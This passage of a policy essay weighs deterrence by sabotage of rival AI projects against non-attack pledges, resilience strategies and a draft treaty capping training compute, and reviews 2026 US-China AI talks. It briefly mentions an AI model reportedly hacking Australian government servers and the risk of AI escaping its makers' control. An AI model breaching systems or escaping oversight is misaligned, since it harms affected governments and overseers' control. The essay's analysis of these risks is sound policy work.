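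Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. That is true of the threat to sabotage, but the saboteur must still fear retaliation. Suppose Chinese leaders are certain that an American project will succeed and dominate them, a loss they rate at 100, and that sabotage would cut its chance of success to 20 per cent. Sabotage then reduces their expected loss by 80. If they rate the loss from nuclear war at 1,000, they should go ahead as long as the attack adds less than 8 percentage points to the risk of war. If they instead give the project a 30 per cent chance of success, and sabotage cuts this to 6 per cent, the limit falls to 2.4 points. Doubt that the project will succeed therefore makes sabotage much less attractive, and a government would have to decide while that doubt was still large.

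The nuclear record suggests that states would be more willing to take the lower steps than the higher ones. This is a problem for MAIM because the lower steps are also the least likely to stop a project.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states could reliably tell who was behind an attack that used AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state can fear sabotage without knowing who would commit it, just as a shopkeeper can fear burglary. But they also say that a state can use early, limited attacks to show a rival that it has crossed a line. This fails if the victim does not know who attacked it or mistakes the attack for a software bug, so a saboteur can hardly stay hidden and still make its demands clear.

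Critics and supporters of the proposal also disagree about who the aggressor would be. Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this description better fits the bid for superintelligence, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect opinion to shift towards this view, since MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. It might, but training an AI model is still a normal business activity, unlike bombing a data centre. Opinion may also have less time to change than it did with the nuclear taboo.

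### Putting a number on it

Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps and gives a probability for each, assuming for simplicity that the United States leads and China is the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is

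0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252

or about 25 per cent.

These figures are one researcher's judgments, and small changes to them alter the result substantially. Adding 10 percentage points to each gives an overall probability of 39 per cent, and subtracting 10 gives 15 per cent. The result also depends on how the steps are defined. The first two alone imply a 42 per cent chance of attacks that cause a serious delay. That includes a chance of about 17 per cent that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down, which is probably the most dangerous outcome.

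Delaney's second step also requires China to attack. If the threat worked perfectly, the United States would hold back and China would not need to attack, so the 25 per cent excludes the most successful form of deterrence. He partly recognises this problem, noting that the United States might choose not to race, at least visibly, if it expected to give way. The estimate is better read as the chance that sabotage forces a slowdown than as the chance that deterrence works.

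According to Delaney, whether such a slowdown would be good depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much the extra time would help researchers make AI safe, and how one values a future shared with China compared with one that the United States dominates. Someone who thinks safety research is hopeless without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one.

### What games and models suggest

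Nobody has observed a race to superintelligence, so researchers have used games to study one. Abecassis reports that in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other in secret. Both sides kept developing AI, but more slowly. He had not seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted development, though he calls this a limited sample. The result is a stable race rather than the stalemate that Hendrycks and colleagues hope for.

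*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on one series of RAND exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can at least match human abilities. Participants discussed an imagined American security crisis with someone playing the national security adviser. Those who thought that the first country to get AGI would have a lasting advantage urged more aggressive responses. That supports MAIM's claim about motives, but people giving advice in an exercise face none of the risks of a real attack.

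RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* is more mathematical. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would gain from cooperating. Suppose, for example, that the United States and China each get a payoff of 3 if neither sabotages the other and 2 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 1. Each is better off sabotaging, so both do, and each ends up with 2 instead of 3.

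In the RAND paper's model, too, cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. In MAIM, the fear of sabotage is supposed to keep rivals from racing, whereas in this model sabotage is the harm they fail to avoid.

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) conclude more hopefully that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. Models can give such different results because the results depend on the payoffs. In the example above, if sabotaging a cooperative rival brought 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the rival would respond by racing recklessly, neither side would want to sabotage the other first. Game theory cannot show how American or Chinese leaders would judge these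 payoffs.

### How AI compares in 2026

AI comes closer to meeting the condition of survivable forces than the other four conditions behind nuclear deterrence. A saboteur with a second-strike capability has some protection against the worst reprisals, and data centres are easy to hit, as the Iranian drone strikes confirmed. But a state racing to build superintelligence can also threaten reprisals if it has nuclear weapons.

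The United States and China lead everyone else in AI, but they are not the only actors that matter. Private companies make many of the important American decisions. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer a preventive war if it saw no other way to stop a rival. A bargain between Washington and Beijing would not remove that danger.

Missile strikes are easy to trace to the state responsible, but covert sabotage, the kind states are most likely to try, is not. States also have trouble seeing what a rival's AI laboratories are doing. The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) reports that during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. The breach had happened in June, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare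 breach* (2026). Australia, an American ally, took about three months to learn what an American company's AI had done to its systems. Chinese intelligence may see more than Australia did, but a rival cannot count on finding out promptly what happens inside a laboratory.

Slow technical change is the condition for nuclear restraint that AI most clearly fails to meet. MAIM is based on the assumption that AI might enable a state to disarm a rival within months. States would have little time to notice such a threat, but without it they would have little reason to sabotage each other.

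Another weakness is that rivals lack a shared understanding of the rules, which they can address by talking. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, notes that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. The nuclear hotline was a similarly modest step, but Washington and Moscow already agreed on what a nuclear attack was. American and Chinese officials would first have to agree on which AI projects are dangerous enough to justify sabotage.

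In 2026 one defence analyst wrote that the United States should, in some circumstances, consider striking Chinese data centres before China develops AGI, while weighing the risk of a general war. Proposals like this make MAIM's threat more credible, but they also give China a reason to hide or fortify its data centres, which would make it harder for the United States to tell what they are for.

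## Restraint on AI by resilience, assurance or treaty

Besides threatening sabotage, rival states could keep an AI race from ending in disaster by promising not to attack each other's projects, making themselves hard to dominate, or agreeing to stop before anyone builds superintelligence. Researchers have worked out a proposal of each kind, and all borrow from nuclear practice. The United States and China began talking about AI risks in 2026, but they have agreed on much less than any of these proposals would require.

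### Promising not to attack

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch China's progress closely, avoid falling far behind, and prepare its infrastructure and population to withstand attacks that use AI. Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence by making a first strike the policy.

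Mazarr borrows the idea of a secure second strike from nuclear strategy because he wants any attacker to expect retaliation. A promise not to attack also has a nuclear precedent. In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they exchange lists of these sites every January.

Mazarr thinks waiting is safe because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. New discoveries would need testing and new weapons would need factories, so no state would suddenly be able to disarm another. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the reverse if AI takes over AI research, and they think a government that kept its promise might not get a second chance to act. Mazarr concedes that leaders' beliefs matter as much as the facts, and that there is too little trust for promises to be enough. In the sabotage game modelled by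 RAND, a bare promise is not enough because it does not change what either side gains by cheating.

The plan is most likely to fail at gathering intelligence. Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the American AI industry to protect them. If China did the same, each government would know less about the other just when it most needed reassurance. Missile submarines avoided this problem because nobody could find them at sea but satellites could count them in port, whereas counting data centres would reveal much less.

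### Living with a rival's lead

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry about a race in which everyone expects the first state with AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. Their goal is to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, rather than to win or slow it.

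The nuclear model for resilience is second-strike capability, which lets a state wait when it gets a doubtful warning of attack. Similarly, a state that could withstand a rival's lead in AI could wait to find out how large the lead was.

This could make sabotage much less tempting. In the earlier example, Chinese leaders were certain that an American project would succeed, and sabotage was worthwhile if it added less than 8 percentage points to the risk of war. If China could limit its loss from an American lead to 20 instead of 100, that threshold would fall to 1.6 points.

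Winning would also be worth less. If it was worth 20 instead of 100, and losing control of the AI still meant a loss of 1,000, racing would make sense only when the risk of losing control was below about 2 per cent, down from 9 per cent. But these benefits come from China's resilience, whereas Frelinger and Mueller are advising the United States. The standoff would be stable only if both sides had this protection, as with second-strike forces.

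Developing the countermeasures in time is probably the hardest step. Cold War navies knew roughly how an enemy would hunt for their submarines and could test quieter ones against their own sonar, but nobody can test a defence against a weapon that an AI has not yet invented. If Delaney is right that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence, the United States and China already have the most important protection. But nuclear weapons would not help against an AI that had escaped its makers' control, and Frelinger and Mueller's strategy leaves both countries free to keep building more powerful systems.

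### Stopping before superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft agreement written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers had a track record of solving the problem of keeping AI under control. The United States and China would lead a coalition and press other countries to join. People could still use existing AI models.

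The main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | Unrestricted |

This limit is strict enough that the agreement would have banned DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

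To enforce the limit, governments would track down the world's AI chips using sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, would have to keep them at a monitored site. Inspectors would at first have constant physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might show whether they were training a new model or running an old one. Sixteen H100s working at half their top speed would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster would be a slow way to break the ban. It would need only about a week to reach 10²², however, so it could easily be used to avoid monitoring.

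The draft treats chips much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty treats uranium, with inspections and export controls on a scarce material that few countries can make. But while a bomb always needs uranium or plutonium, better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed cap on training weakens over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall threefold each year. At that rate, developers in late 2026 could match DeepSeek-R1 with about 5 × 10²³ operations, half the limit of 10²⁴. In a little over four years, an ability that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take fewer than 10²², few enough that developers could train it without permission.

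The draft therefore also bans research that would lead towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments would interview these researchers and encourage whistleblowers, and inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

If the agreement ever took effect, the research ban would be the part most likely to fail. The Soviet Union hid a huge biological weapons programme for years, and a secret group of AI researchers could be far smaller and would need no factories. The chips would also still exist, so a country that left the agreement could resume large training runs quickly. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes doubts that traditional arms control suits AGI at all, and suggests alternatives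 such as an "AI cartel".

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would mean giving up useful technology and America's lead, and that inspections might expose secrets. They judged in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to it. They suggest building up to it in stages, starting with confidence-building and greater openness.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

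The two governments took a first step of this kind in September 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York. The talks left out American export controls on chips. Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also reports that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

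The White House said both leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese government's announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls the same talks the "AI Dialogue". The lack of a definition of an incident matters more than the name. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to count or what each side would have to tell the other.

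In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

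Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons (Nover, *China says no to AI-powered nukes*). But neither side has explained how the new understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

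None of this is a treaty, and the announced terms include no inspections or penalties. The military pledge would be very hard to check in any case. From outside, an officer who weighs an AI's advice looks much like one who approves it automatically, and a government could remove the officer by changing software. Leaders have reasons of their own to keep control of their weapons, so they may honour the pledge in peacetime. In a war, they might fear that waiting for a human would let the enemy act first. The pledge would preserve the kind of check that Petrov provided when he distrusted his computer, though people also misread events, as B-59's captain did.

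Some people have compared the incident channel to the hotline of 1963. Leaders could use the hotline for any message, so nobody had to define an emergency. An alert system is more demanding because a government must report its own failures, perhaps including secret ones. A closer precedent is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about accidents that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The public terms of the AI channel are vaguer than those of either agreement, and in November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to set up.

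On AI, the United States and China have reached roughly the stage of the hotline agreement, with fewer practical details settled. The test ban followed that agreement within two months, but only after years of negotiation. The United States and China have announced no talks on a comparable limit for AI. Their next chance to go further is a summit in Miami in mid-December.

### A sovereign by the back door

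Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office, has warned that these talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The September deal gives nobody power over either country, so he has little cause for concern.

Mazarr's plan and AGI Rideout would make a sovereign less likely. A state with a decisive lead in AI might become the single dominant power that Bostrom thinks could take the place of a world government, but not if a rival could withstand that lead.

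The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues comes much closer to creating a sovereign. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. The coalition would start with export controls, sanctions and visa bans against countries that refused to join or broke the rules, and could go on to disrupt their AI projects. It could force a weak country outside the coalition to follow rules that country had never accepted, but a nuclear-armed country such as Russia would be much harder to coerce.

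No authority would stand above the United States and China, and neither could outvote the other on a two-member council. If one caught the other cheating, it could protest, leave the agreement or try sabotage, which would bring back the dangers of MAIM. This arrangement resembles the two levels of the nuclear order, except that the leading states would accept the same limits as everyone else. If they kept to those limits, they would be a better example of restraint without a world state than the five nuclear powers, which kept their own bombs.

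The agreement would also require governments to track researchers and chips, which would give them more power over their own citizens. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse this power, but they think the present course is worse, since a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave as few as one to ten people in charge of it.

If the research ban failed and training kept needing less computing power, ordinary computers would eventually be enough to build a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them all, and think it would be wrong to try. The coalition would then have to let its limits lapse or police home computers everywhere, which would take something much closer to a world state.
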